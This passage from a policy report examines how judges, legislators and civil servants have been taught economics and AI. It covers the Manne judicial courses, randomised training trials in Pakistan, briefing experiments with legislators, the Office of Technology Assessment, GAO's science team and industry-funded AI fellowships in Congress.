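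Baye and Wright argue that the parties have their own economists and pay for an appeal only when they think the judge made a mistake. But a party may also appeal a correct ruling because a lot of money is at stake, and complex cases probably involve more money. Parties may leave a bad ruling unappealed because they have run out of money or settled the case. An appeal may also concern a legal error unrelated to economics.

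Appeal rates are also harder to interpret when so many judges have taken the same course. By the late 1990s, about half of federal appeals cases had a judge on the panel who had taken it. A party that lost before a trained trial judge might not appeal because the appeals judges were likely to reason the same way. The appeal rate would then fall even if the judges' economics was no better.

Judges also chose whether to take the courses. Those who gave up weeks to study economics may have been more curious or diligent than their colleagues, and parties might have appealed their decisions less often even without the training. Baye and Wright controlled for the appointing president's party, earlier antitrust cases and postgraduate degrees, but those are crude measures of curiosity. They compared different judges with one another, whereas Ash and colleagues compared each judge's rulings with that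 judge's earlier ones. Wright taught at George Mason, which ran the courses, and later led a workshop on antitrust economics for judges there.

### What judges took from their teachers

On the appeals courts, judges born in the 1920s were the most likely to take the course, followed by those born in the 1930s. A judge born in 1925 who took it in 1980 was 55. Ash and colleagues give no separate estimates by age, so older judges may have changed less than younger ones. Still, most of the judges they studied were probably in their fifties or sixties, close to the average age of today's senators, and a few weeks of teaching changed how the judges wrote and ruled. This is strong evidence that officials of that age can learn a new technical way of thinking.

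Economics is easier to teach this way than AI, because a judge who learned about supply and demand in 1980 could still use it in 2000. An AI course would have to concentrate on lasting skills, such as telling whether a test measures what its designer claims. That skill is closer to statistics than to the economic concepts the judges took up, and closer to the skills needed in complex antitrust cases, where basic training made no visible difference.

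The judges also took on some of their teachers' outlook. They ruled against agencies more often, though they could have learned about the costs of regulation without doing so. Whether that was an improvement depends partly on whether the agencies had been overreaching, which Ash and colleagues leave open. They also point out that the teachers kept within mainstream economics, so the judges weren't learning anything that economists of the time would have called false.

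Respectable teaching may persuade judges better than propaganda, because judges are sceptical by profession and would have discounted a course that simply argued for business. Ash and colleagues suggest that academic economists were more convincing because their profession obliged them to report their analysis honestly. An organiser can still influence judges by choosing which honest analyses they hear. A course that spent many hours on the costs of environmental rules and few on the harm from pollution would push judges in one direction without making any false statements.

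The courses influenced even judges who recognised the teachers' politics. Robert Carter, a district judge who called himself a social progressive, thought the economists had "Neanderthal views on race and social policy". He still said the course had led him to weigh the cost of a social good against the gain from it.

### Who teaches judges about AI

Manne's Center still trains judges. Its economics institute now lasts six days, and George Mason University's *Upcoming Events* lists a four-day workshop for judges in April 2027 on AI, economics, law and national security. The university has also offered *Judging by Numbers*, a course that taught statistics, data and AI from first principles with hands-on exercises. That course is closer to what a judge would need to question an expert about how a developer tested a model.

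Critics of the original course could see which companies had paid for it. Federal courts now publish the funders, speakers and topics of private seminars for judges, but the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Washington's *Report of Privately Funded Seminars* (2026) lists the George Mason University Foundation as the only funder of the university's courses and does not show the foundation's donors. The report also lists a class on AI, neuroscience and the law in a 2024 judges' programme at Duke University, and names the Duke Endowment as funder.

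A large share of the new teaching comes from companies that sell AI to courts and lawyers. In 2024 the National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that supports state courts, partnered with the Thomson Reuters Institute to teach judges about AI. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, and more federal judges had tried Westlaw's AI research tool than ChatGPT. The head of product for CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' AI assistant for lawyers, taught the first webinar with a consultant to the Center, according to the company's *AI Policy Consortium Kicks Off Educational Series* (2024). The State Justice Institute reports that the partnership now offers free courses for judges and court staff. At a conference for Pennsylvania trial judges, WashU Law led a panel where Thomson Reuters and its rival LexisNexis showed unreleased AI tools for judges.

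These companies know the products well, and no study has measured whether their teaching changes how judges rule. The risk is probably that they neglect some topics, which is subtler than a bias towards business. A company that sells legal AI has good reason to warn judges about invented citations, because those errors embarrass customers and hurt sales. It has less reason to teach judges about whether courts should use such tools at all, or how to question a developer's evidence about its own product. Lessons on using AI carefully in chambers also do little to help a judge decide a lawsuit over a harmful model.

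AI courses for judges are also much shorter than Manne's. Duquesne University's *AI and the Courts* series offers two-hour sessions over Zoom, and the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi held a 75-minute panel on AI at a conference in May 2026. If Manne's judges studied six hours a day, six days a week for two weeks, they had 72 hours of teaching, 36 times as much as in one Duquesne session. A two-hour webinar is unlikely to have the benefits or the influence of the economics course.

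One early class had 19 judges. At 20 judges a class and two classes a year, teaching the roughly 870 life-tenured federal judges once would take about 22 years, by which time much of what the first class learned about AI would be obsolete. At two classes a month, it would take less than two years. The courts could pay for the classes themselves, so they would not need donors, but they would still need to choose teachers who disagree with one another on contested questions. Few federal judges recall their own administration offering them any AI training, but most of those who were offered it went. If a course had more applicants than places, the courts could assign the places by lottery and later compare the rulings of the judges who got in with those of the judges still waiting.

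## Randomised trials of training and briefing officials

Researchers have run randomised trials of courses and briefings for officials, though not yet with American federal judges. Because chance decides which officials receive the teaching, the groups should be alike in ability, curiosity and politics, so a later difference too large to be luck must come from the teaching. This removes the main doubt about the Manne programme, whose judges chose to attend. However, the outcome the researchers measured may still have little to do with understanding.

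### An econometrics book for new officials in Pakistan

*Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2021) reports the trial that comes closest to testing what officials learned. The researchers taught econometrics, the statistical methods economists use to separate cause from coincidence, to some trainees at an elite civil service academy in Pakistan.

The participants, whom Mehmood and colleagues misleadingly call "deputy ministers", were new recruits, 27 years old on average, who had passed an exam that selects about 200 of 15,000 candidates a year. The trial is therefore evidence about teaching very able people in their twenties, which makes its results less surprising. Markus Goldstein, in the World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?*, wrongly described the participants as "definitely not at the beginning of their careers"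 and took the trial as evidence for continuing education.

Each trainee first chose between two books. *Mastering 'Metrics*, an econometrics book, explains randomised trials, difference-in-differences and regression discontinuity, the methods behind much of the evidence on judges and Brazilian schools. *Mindsight* is a self-help book. A lottery then decided which book each trainee got. Trainees who chose *Mastering 'Metrics* had a 60% chance of getting it, and those who chose *Mindsight* had a 15% chance of getting *Mastering 'Metrics* instead.

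Suppose 100 trainees choose each book. Then 75 people receive the econometrics book, and 60 of them (80%) wanted it. Of the 125 who receive the self-help book, only 40 (32%) wanted econometrics. Simply comparing the two groups would confuse the effect of the book with the effect of interest in the subject, so Mehmood and colleagues adjusted for each trainee's choice. The effects looked similar for keen and reluctant trainees, which is encouraging for any institution considering a compulsory course. However, a trial with 190 people would detect only a large difference between them.

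Trainees in both groups then wrote a 1,500-word summary of their book and another 1,500 words on how to apply it at work. Four months later the groups met separately on Zoom for a presentation by the best essayists, a half-hour video lecture by one of their book's authors and a discussion. The work counted for 5% of the academy's graduation requirements, and the top essayists in each group won shopping vouchers worth up to $150. The self-help readers had the same deadlines, prizes and attention, so none of those can explain the results.

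On the academy's exams, trainees who read the econometrics book scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher in research methods and 0.5 higher in public policy. Those gains would move someone in the middle of the comparison group up to roughly the 79th and 69th percentiles. Teamwork scores didn't change, so the readers weren't simply trying harder at everything. All the trainees had attended the same eight-week workshops before these exams, and the book probably helped its readers get more out of them. The research-methods exam also covered some of the same material as the book.

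### What the trainees did with the evidence

Six months after handing out the books, Mehmood and colleagues tested whether the trainees would use what they had learned. The trainees had to choose between treating schoolchildren for intestinal worms and building school computer labs in a small town in Balochistan, a decision that officials of similar rank faced at the time. On average, they expected deworming to raise the children's later earnings by about 5%. They then read a summary of a 20-year trial that had found a 13% rise in hourly earnings. To offset any wish to please them, the researchers recommended the computer labs in the instructions.

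The econometrics readers moved their estimates towards 13%. Most self-help readers didn't change theirs, and a few moved away from the evidence. Among econometrics readers who had expected less than 13%, the share choosing deworming doubled from 40% to 80%. Those who had expected more didn't clearly change their choice. The econometrics readers also said they would spend several thousand dollars more of public money on a trial's results, and less on figures that showed only a correlation.

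The course had taught the trainees to give more weight to a strong kind of evidence, but they had only a summary of the study and no way to catch a mistake in it. According to the summary, dewormed children had up to three extra years of schooling, but the original study, by the economist Michael Kremer and colleagues, had reported the effects of two to three extra years of deworming. An official who reads a developer's summary of its own safety test would have similar difficulty catching a mistake.

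*Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, a conference presentation by Mehmood, Chen and Naseer (2023), reports how the trainees acted in their official duties a year after the course. The econometrics readers were twice as likely to recommend funding for the policy with trial evidence, and the sums they recommended tripled. That policy was deworming, and the comparison policies were school and orphanage renovations, according to the registry entry of the same title (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2022). These recommendations matter more than answers on a questionnaire, but the researchers had already shown them the evidence on deworming, so the result doesn't show that the trainees looked for evidence on anything else. The researchers also registered these outcomes more than a year after writing up their first results, so the registration can't show that they chose the outcomes in advance.

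### Training Pakistani judges to use AI

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) was a much larger trial and dealt with AI itself. It enrolled 1,559 Pakistani trial judges, about half of the country's total. The judges were 43 on average and had served for more than 11 years, so they are a better match for officials elsewhere than the trainees are. Ash and Chen were each involved in several of these studies, so a few researchers produced much of the best evidence on this subject.

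The team built JudgeGPT, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches Pakistani judgments and statutes before it answers. One group of 1,197 judges got the chatbot and a course on how to use it in their work. Another 180 got the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and 182 got only the general course. The JudgeGPT course had six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with assignments and a final project. Before the trial, about a quarter of the judges said they were familiar with tools like ChatGPT.

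Judges who took the JudgeGPT course used the chatbot about four times as much as judges who had access to it but took only the general course. They also asked it more often to improve or summarise text and less often to answer open-ended legal questions, where its answers are harder for a judge to check and more likely to include something invented. Nine hours of lectures and some homework seem to have taught these working judges, who were in their forties, a little about which answers to distrust, a skill that is part of AI governance competence.

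Mehmood and colleagues also report that courts with more of these judges resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%, and appeals fell slightly. This result is less secure than the results on use, because a district's exposure may depend partly on how many of its judges signed up early. The AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments, describes a second lottery among 580 judges in October 2024. The group sizes imply that all 979 judges who had enrolled earlier ended up taking the JudgeGPT course, and that both comparison groups came from the later 580. The last batch to take the course began in December 2024, shortly before the study's court records end, so the extra cases must come almost entirely from the earlier judges. However, districts with more and fewer trained judges looked alike beforehand.

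None of the measured outcomes shows whether a judge who took the course could question an expert about how a developer had tested its model.

The evidence for shorter courses is weaker. Kayani and Shah (2026), in *Strengthening Judicial Independence*, gave about 180 Pakistani judges four hours of online economics teaching over two days in December 2025. A random half took a test of "judicial rationality" before the course and the rest took it afterwards. Kayani and Shah found a significant effect in "at least one" of their statistical models, which is weak support because trying several models makes a chance finding more likely. They suggest that the course's length and depth may have affected the result.

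Some reports on AI training for officials have no comparison group. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) describes productivity gains in two Brazilian government cases after staff learned a structured method for using AI. In one case, staff in a health department's internal control office also got a custom AI tool that draws on the office's legal texts. Without a similar office that got the tool but not the course, we can't separate the effects of the two.

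### Briefing legislators one at a time

Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, tested whether a single briefing changes legislators' positions. He worked as an intern for the bipartisan Veterans Caucus in an unnamed American state legislature. He chose 16 bills on veterans' affairs and 76 members of the lower house. For each member, he picked four of the bills at random and went through them in a face-to-face meeting, with a short research report on what each bill would change and what it would cost.

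Zelizer briefed each member on some bills and not others, so he could compare the same person's behaviour on both. Members cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he briefed them on and 8.1% of the rest. That is a large effect for one conversation, but cosponsoring shows support rather than knowledge, and the meeting may only have reminded members that a bill existed.

The best evidence against that explanation comes from a bill with a serious drafting error, which Zelizer covered critically in his briefings. Members he had briefed on it were 16 points less likely to cosponsor it and 17 points less likely to vote for it, even though the sponsor had corrected the error by then. If the meetings had worked only as reminders, support should have risen. But on average only 19 members were briefed on each bill, so the drop in votes amounts to about three people.

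Information also spread among colleagues. Zelizer repeated the experiment the next year and tracked members who shared an office with someone he had briefed. Across both years, having a briefed officemate had nearly 80% of the effect of a direct briefing. This effect appeared only on bills that reached the floor, which suggests that members asked their officemates when they had to vote. Ash, Chen and Naidu found little sign of such learning among judges. Legislators apparently rely on informed colleagues, as the Rutgers project on scientifically trained members assumes, though sharing an office makes that unusually easy.

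In another experiment, members of a bipartisan freshman caucus discussed randomly chosen bills at their meetings. Discussion raised support for those bills, most of all among members outside the sponsor's party. One-to-one briefings mainly persuaded members who were already inclined to agree, which would tend to push the parties further apart.

Zelizer also compared cosponsorship before and after the legislature abolished its joint committee on veterans' affairs, which happened years before the experiments. The median House member cosponsored 12.5% of veterans' bills while the committee existed and 4.7% in the next assembly. Other things may also have changed, but support for other kinds of bill did not fall in the same way. If losing the committee explains the drop, an institution can lose knowledge of a subject even when its members stay the same.

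### The same facts from a lobbyist

Lobbyists also bring legislators expertise, often more than staff can offer. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments, run between 2016 and 2018, that tested whether lobbying changes legislators' minds. In a southern legislature, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues briefed some members in person, and a Veterans Caucus staffer gave other members the same information about the same bills.

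The staffer's briefings raised support by about 4 percentage points, while the campaigner's had no detectable effect. The campaigner knew the legislature well and met 22 of the 24 members assigned to him, so lack of access doesn't explain the difference. The raw gap between the staffer's group and members who heard from neither was over 10 points, but by chance the staffer's group had more than its share of two bills that were already popular.

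The other three experiments took place in a well-staffed northern legislature. Two professional lobbyists for colleges and universities emailed members information about education funding and asked them to support it on Twitter. None of the three produced a clear effect, and in the last one nobody in either group tweeted.

Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators are cautious about information from lobbyists. That is plausible, but the direct comparison involved only one campaigner and one staffer. Zelizer gave the original briefings himself, and the later study used the same staffer, so the trusted adviser was probably one of the researchers. A different staffer might have done worse.

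The lobbyists also arrived after others had drafted the bills. The bail insurers' trade group influenced Idaho's law during the drafting, and counting cosponsors would not have measured that influence. Lobbyists who know AI well may have more effect on a bill's definitions than on how many members support it.

### Brazilian mayors and tax reminders

Briefings can also change what governments do. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, in *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), ran experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one experiment, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy research and changed their beliefs when they saw them. They put more value on studies with larger samples, which suggests they could judge the quality of evidence to some extent.

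In the other experiment, some mayors learned about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made their towns 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. Unlike a rule on testing AI models, the letters are cheap and hardly controversial, and a mayor can order them without understanding the statistics behind them.

Mehmood, Naseer and Chen designed a sharper test using the same policy. They trained 230 Pakistani tax officers in either econometrics or an unrelated subject, then showed half of them a randomised trial of reminder letters and the other half a study that found only a correlation. If training helps officials tell good evidence from bad, the econometrics group should respond more to the trial than to the correlational study. In January 2023 they had the data but had not yet analysed them.

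### Emails to legislators about AI

The one large American trial on AI itself tested whether legislators would pay attention. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Each office received one of six messages, with an invitation to a webinar in December. Some messages told a story, such as one about a man police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the rest only described the think tank. The messages also stressed either ethics or economic competition.

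Engagement meant clicking on a link, or registering for or attending the webinar. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports that it was 28% higher with expert information than with the plain description, and 34% higher with a story. These are relative increases, so if 10 of 100 offices had responded to the plain description, about 13 of 100 would have responded to either of the others. Schiff and Schiff treat stories and expertise as equally effective, and the ethical and economic messages also did equally well.

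A click is very weak evidence of understanding, and the person who clicked may have been an aide. The trial does show that technical detail isn't the only way to interest legislators in a technical subject. Offices in well-staffed legislatures responded more, so a campaign of free emails would mostly reach the places that need it least. However, legislators in states that had not yet passed AI laws also responded more.

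Those emails went out before ChatGPT existed. In 2025, legislators in all 50 states introduced bills on AI, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Few offices now need an email to notice AI, and a webinar invitation competes with many others, some from companies that the bills would regulate. AI has also become a more partisan issue in the states, as Jacobson and colleagues describe, so a message about ethics might no longer appeal equally to both parties.

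### What courses and briefings changed

| Trial | Teaching | What moved |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistani trainees | A book, two essays and a Zoom session | Exam scores, beliefs and funding requests |
| Pakistani judges, JudgeGPT | Nine hours of lectures, with assignments | How much and how they used AI; probably cases resolved |
| Pakistani judges, economics | Four hours of teaching | A test score, in at least one model |
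| State legislators, staffer | One meeting | Cosponsorship, and votes on one flawed bill |
| State legislators, lobbyists | A meeting, or one or two messages | Nothing detectable |
| Brazilian mayors | Information about research findings | Beliefs and a tax policy |
| State legislators, AI emails | One email | Clicks and webinar attendance |

Courses can teach officials, while briefings mostly inform them, but class time explains less of the difference than one might expect. The Pakistani trainees spent only about an hour and a half together online, not much longer than the federal appeals court's 75-minute panel on AI. They learned because they also had to read a book and write 3,000 words that counted towards their future postings. Nobody grades legislators or life-tenured judges, so an institution that wants the same results would have to find another reason for them to do the reading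 and writing.

A briefing may be enough when someone else has worked out a good answer and the official only has to recognise it. Members could act on Zelizer's warning about a drafting error without being able to spot the next one themselves. Officials who must judge an unfamiliar safety test need the kind of teaching that raised exam scores, and no trial has yet tested what sitting legislators know after receiving it.

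One obstacle is the number of people such a trial needs. A standard rule of thumb is

n ≈ 16/d²

where n is the number of people in each of two groups and d is the smallest effect, in standard deviations, that the trial should reliably detect. A gain of 0.8, like the one in research methods, needs only 25 people per group. A gain of 0.5 needs 64, and a gain of 0.2, which is more realistic for busy officials who do half the reading, needs 400. That is 800 people in all, more than the whole of Congress, and many members would refuse to sit the test. Congressional aides would be easier to recruit. There are thousands of them, and since they prepare the members' questions, what they learn may matter more.

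## Technical staff and fellowships in legislatures

Many of the aides who prepare members' questions already belong to the younger generation that reformers expect to understand AI better. About 60% of congressional staff are under 35 and three quarters are under 40, according to the *Congressional Capacity Brief*. If growing up with computers were enough, Congress would probably understand AI by now. But few aides are specialists. Only 2% have doctorates, by the Brennan Center's count, and the average aide has worked in Congress for 3.1 years. Kevin Kosar argues that Congress needs professionals around its amateurs, but this leaves open how many it needs, in which subjects and for how long. Congress had its own expert advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment for more than two decades before abolishing it.

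### The Office of Technology Assessment

In the 1960s, members of Congress complained that they depended on the executive branch for technical advice. Senator Edward Bartlett pointed out in 1963 that committees got their advice on scientific programmes from the scientists who had thought them up and would spend the money. People now make a similar complaint about legislatures' reliance on AI companies. In October 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give it early warning of the good and bad effects of new technology. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) describes how the office worked.

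1. A committee chair asked for a study, either personally or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The office's board and director could also start one.
2. The board, made up of six senators and six representatives split equally between the parties, oversaw the choice of studies.
3. Staff and outside contractors did the research, with advice from a panel of experts and interested groups.
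4. After outside review, the office sent the committee a report that set out the options without recommending one.

The office made no recommendations, which made it useful to members who wanted to know the consequences of a choice without being told what to choose. It produced about 750 reports, background papers and other documents. It had at most 143 permanent staff, plus many contractors, and cost about $22 million a year when it closed. According to the Brennan Center, during the debates on the Clean Air Act in the 1980s and 1990s its staff wrote a report on air pollution and modelled the effects of different provisions for the committees drafting the law. A committee writing a law on testing AI models would need similar help.

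### Why Congress closed it

The most common complaint was that the office was too slow. Full studies could take 18 months or more, partly because of the outside review that made them trustworthy. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House Science Committee, said in 2001 that reports too often arrived well after Congress had decided.

Some Republicans also thought the office was biased. The worst dispute was over its study of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the office's independence and quality control but accused one of its divisions of trying to discredit the plan. Three analysts whom the office's director asked to review the study commended it, but Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence. Rush Holt, a physicist who later served in Congress,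 said in 2016 that the office had simply seen that the technology would not work as claimed. An office that told Congress whether an AI model was dangerous would probably face the same accusation, and a good study might not settle the dispute.

The rules for requesting studies made the suspicion worse. Democrats controlled the House throughout the office's existence, so a House Republican who wanted a study usually had to go through a Democratic chairman.

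Republicans won the House in November 1994 after 40 years in the minority, and the next year the new majority cut funding for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill, told the House "I admit OTA has done a good job", but argued that other bodies could do the same work. A proposal to move most of the staff into the Congressional Research Service, with a budget of $15 million, failed. This turnover removed a source of knowledge from Congress, although the newcomers were on average no older than the members they replaced.

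### After 1995

Packard's argument holds up badly. Congress at first asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, for more studies, but its requests soon fell back to their earlier level. The Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, were supposed to take on the rest. Between 1994 and 2015, however, the Congressional Research Service lost more than 27% of its staff and the GAO lost nearly 35%, according to the Brennan Center.

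It is harder to show that Congress made worse laws because the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed. The Brennan Center's main example is a "virtual fence" of sensors and cameras on the border, on which Congress spent nearly $1 billion between 2005 and 2011 before the government cancelled it. Boeing, the contractor, told Congress in 2007 that it was using proven technology. There was evidence of technical problems that year, but apparently nobody raised it in Congress's oversight of the project. Better technical staff might have done so. But an office that took 18 months to complete a study might have been too late, and Congress also misjudged projects while the OTA was open. Nobody has compared Congress with a similar legislature that kept its office.

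The House also cut its committee staff by 35% that year, which makes it even harder to isolate the effect of closing the OTA. These figures are based on counts of names in telephone directories, because neither chamber keeps an official tally (Petersen 2023, *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*; Petersen and Wolanin 2023, *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022*).

| Committee staff | 1980 | 1994 | 1995 | Latest |
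|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 1,991 | 1,947 | 1,258 | 1,170 (2023) |
| Senate | 1,307 | 1,094 | 915 | 1,194 (2022) |

The House never reversed the cut to its committee staff, while the Senate has recovered most of its losses. Noveck (2025) testified to a House committee that committee staff are roughly 40% smaller than in 1980. The directories show a similar decline for the House alone, but only about 28% for both chambers together.

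House members have also moved aides out of Washington. Their personal staff there fell by 11% between 1977 and 2023, while their district office staff, who mostly help constituents, grew by almost a quarter. Some of the remaining committee jobs have shifted from policy to communications. The House Judiciary Committee had about 25 policy aides for every communications aide in 2001 and about five for every one some years later, according to Casey Burgat in the R Street Institute's *Is Congress expanding its knowledge to meet oversight demands?*.

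Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could reopen the OTA by funding it and appointing a new board. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final spending law left the money out. Another attempt failed in the House on a mostly party-line vote.

### The GAO's science team

In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) set up a science and technology team that took on much of the role of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The team grew from 49 people that year to 157 by August 2023. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) projected 175 for 2025, including 42 people with doctorates. Their fields range from microbiology to aerospace engineering, so only some of them know AI well.

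The team's designers seem to have learned from the complaints about slowness. The team published 32 full assessments between 2019 and early 2025, but it also writes two-page notes that take about three months. It answers questions directly too, sometimes within a day, and did so more than 90 times in 2024. In 2023 and 2024 it advised on 17 draft bills, many of them about AI. Its experts once worked with a committee's staff for six months on several AI bills before members voted on amendments. This is the best evidence that in-house specialists help Congress write AI law, though it comes from the GAO itself and doesn't show what the advice changed.

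Congress asked the National Academy of Public Administration to study the scientific advice it receives. In 2019 the academy found gaps, including in help with finding experts, according to the American Institute of Physics. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) believes it has largely closed them. Kosar told Transformer that the GAO's team is "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for the Office of Technology Assessment.

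The team does have an advantage over fellows and think tanks in how much aides are likely to trust it. The Brennan Center cites a study of congressional aides in which even the most ideological trusted Congress's own support agencies twice as much as outside sources that shared their politics. If both parties on a committee accept the same account of what a safety test can detect, they can argue about the rule instead of the facts.

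But the team is as exposed to budget cuts as the OTA was. Congress has never given the GAO a statutory duty to assess technology, only instructions in the reports that accompany its spending bills. When some in Congress proposed deep cuts to the GAO, an advocacy group warned in the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* that 2,200 jobs were at risk and that technology assessment might disappear. The cuts so far have been much smaller, but the GAO's 2027 budget request would fund about a tenth fewer posts than the agency had in autumn 2024. A GAO official told FedScoop that the changes had had "a strong impact".

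### What senior aides say they lack

In 2016 the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional offices, surveyed chiefs of staff, legislative directors and other senior aides. About 130 answered the questions on how well Congress works. Of these, 81% called access to nonpartisan expertise inside the legislative branch "very important", but only 24% were "very satisfied" with it (Goldschmidt 2017, *State of the Congress*).

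Another 44% were "somewhat satisfied", which people often leave out when they quote these two numbers as proof of a crisis. Brookings' *Congress has a capacity problem* subtracts the dissatisfied from the satisfied to get a net score of +49 points, and concludes that aides did not find the problem very threatening. Aides were much less satisfied with their colleagues' skills (15% very satisfied) and with the time and resources members have to understand legislation (6%), and without time to read them, more expert reports won't help much.

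When the foundation asked again in 2023, the share of aides who were very satisfied with their access to expertise had risen 20 points in a year, according to *State of the Congress 2024* (Goldschmidt, 2024). The report credits a House committee's work on modernising Congress, and the growth of the GAO's team may also have helped. But only 5% of the aides invited took part, so the rise could partly reflect who chose to answer. Like the surveys of local officials, these surveys measure only how well informed people feel.

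### Parliamentary offices in Germany and Britain

Germany's parliament set up a technology assessment office in 1990, and a research institute in Karlsruhe runs it. According to Transformer, the office published one of the first parliamentary studies of generative AI, within six months of ChatGPT's release. Transformer attributes this speed to Germany having kept the office.

The German parliament's technology assessment office was probably not as far ahead of its counterparts on generative AI as its early study suggests. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) published a two-page note on the subject in June 2023, only about two months after the German study, although the GAO's full assessments did not appear until 2024. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, established in 1989, did not publish its explainer on AI until December 2023, and a briefing on the policy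 implications followed a month later. But it had already written in 2020 about interpretable machine learning, the study of how to explain a model's outputs. The British office usually produces briefings of about four pages, which a member can read before a debate, while the German office writes longer studies for committees.

An office can be quick because it already has someone who knows the subject, which is more likely if the office is permanent. But we can't tell from publication dates whether members read the studies or asked ministers better questions afterwards. Unlike members in Washington, those in Berlin and London mainly need help finding the weak points in bills that ministries have written.

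The British Parliament also keeps a database of more than 15,000 outside organisations that its committees can call on, according to the Brennan Center for Justice's *Congress Is Woefully Unprepared to Regulate Tech* (2023). In Washington, committee staff tend to invite witnesses they already know, and lobbyists often suggest names.

### How fellowships work

Fellowships are the quickest way to put a technical expert in a particular office. In most programmes, an outside body recruits people with technical training, a panel interviews them, and congressional offices choose among them. The outside body pays the fellow, who works alongside the office's staff.

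The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs the oldest large fellowship programme, which has sent scientists and engineers to Congress since 1973. Most of its congressional fellows have doctorates and stay for a year. TechCongress, which began in 2016, places technologists in the offices of members and committees. The Horizon Fellowship places specialists in AI and other new technologies in Congress and federal agencies for up to two years.

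*What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2026) describes a group of six AI fellows that the AAAS put together in the summer of 2023 as interest in AI surged. One of them was Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist who had spent 19 years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Wagstaff had a panel interview on 15 August, received a job offer on 18 August, and flew to Washington on 30 August to work for Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat.

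Wagstaff analysed proposed AI laws, met companies and constituents, taught the office's staff to use AI and listed ideas for bills, from which Kelly chose. One became the Consumers LEARN AI Act, which would have the Commerce Department teach the public what AI can and cannot do. Kelly introduced it with a Republican, Mike Rounds, in July 2024, less than a year after Wagstaff arrived. It went to the Commerce Committee, and its sponsors reintroduced it in May 2025, combined with another bill on AI education. Wagstaff's fellowship was over by then, and the bill has not become law.

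Offices want more fellows than they can get. Wagstaff counted 36 AAAS congressional fellows for about 90 openings. Offices can also send their own aides on courses. Stanford University holds an annual AI boot camp of about three days for congressional staff. The Foundation for American Innovation runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship for mid-career staff in Congress and the administration, who keep their jobs while they take part. It also helps run a network for more senior policymakers, with dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Samuel Hammond, who works at the foundation, told Transformer that technical talent is scarce everywhere but "especially on the right", and that aides come to him having been told only that their boss wants to do something on AI.

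These courses reach people who already know how Congress works and so don't need the months that a new engineer spends learning procedure. However, three days is a short time to learn how developers test models, and the randomised trials suggest that officials learn more when they have to do written work.

There is little good evidence about what the placements achieve. The share of former fellows who stay in government is a flawed measure, because some people who apply for a fellowship in Congress would have taken government jobs anyway. A better test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. A study could also compare offices that got a fellow with offices that asked for one and didn't, though imperfectly, because fellows probably choose the most interesting offices. No programme seems to have published either comparison.

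### Who pays for the fellows

Critics say that fellowships have too many links to the technology industry. Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped to pay for the AAAS's group of AI fellows. In October it had reported that Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for Horizon's fellows. Some critics feared that these fellows would steer Congress towards the catastrophic AI risks that concern Open Philanthropy and away from present harms such as discrimination.

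Both complaints could be true even if no funder tells a fellow what to write. A funder can choose which kinds of expert to support, just as Henry Manne chose which economists taught which subjects to judges. A fellow who hopes to work for an AI company afterwards has a reason not to annoy it. A fellow may also be more persuasive than a lobbyist, as the staffer was in the experiments by Camp and colleagues, because coworkers may not ask who funds the fellow.

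Defenders reply that fellows work for the member, who can ignore their advice. Wagstaff could propose bills, but Kelly decided which ones to pursue. This is a safeguard against advice the member disagrees with, but a weaker one against an incomplete shortlist, because a member who knows little about AI may not notice that something is missing.

Without fellows, legislative offices would probably rely on company briefings. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI $6 million between them, according to Transformer. Together, the four spent slightly more than the OTA's last annual budget, which was about $45 million in today's money. An office without its own expert will hear from these companies anyway, and even a fellow with industry ties can help it question them. Funding fellowships from sources with different views would also help, provided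 that offices know who the funders are.

Kosar thinks these fellowships are broadly good, especially if they persuade technical people to stay in government. But he asks why Congress relies on the private sector for brainpower "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself". Pay is one obstacle, since AI companies offer salaries and shares that Congress can't match. Kosar says Congress only needs people who know far more than the average legislator, not people at the cutting edge. He thinks the bigger obstacle is political, because many voters believe Congress already has too many staff.

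### How long one adviser takes, and what it costs

| Route | Time until an office gets help | Approximate cost | How long the help lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow | Two weeks in the 2023 AI group; about ten months in a normal AAAS cycle | Nothing to the office; an outside body pays | Usually one year |
| Direct hire | Probably a few months | Up to $283,000 a year | About three years |
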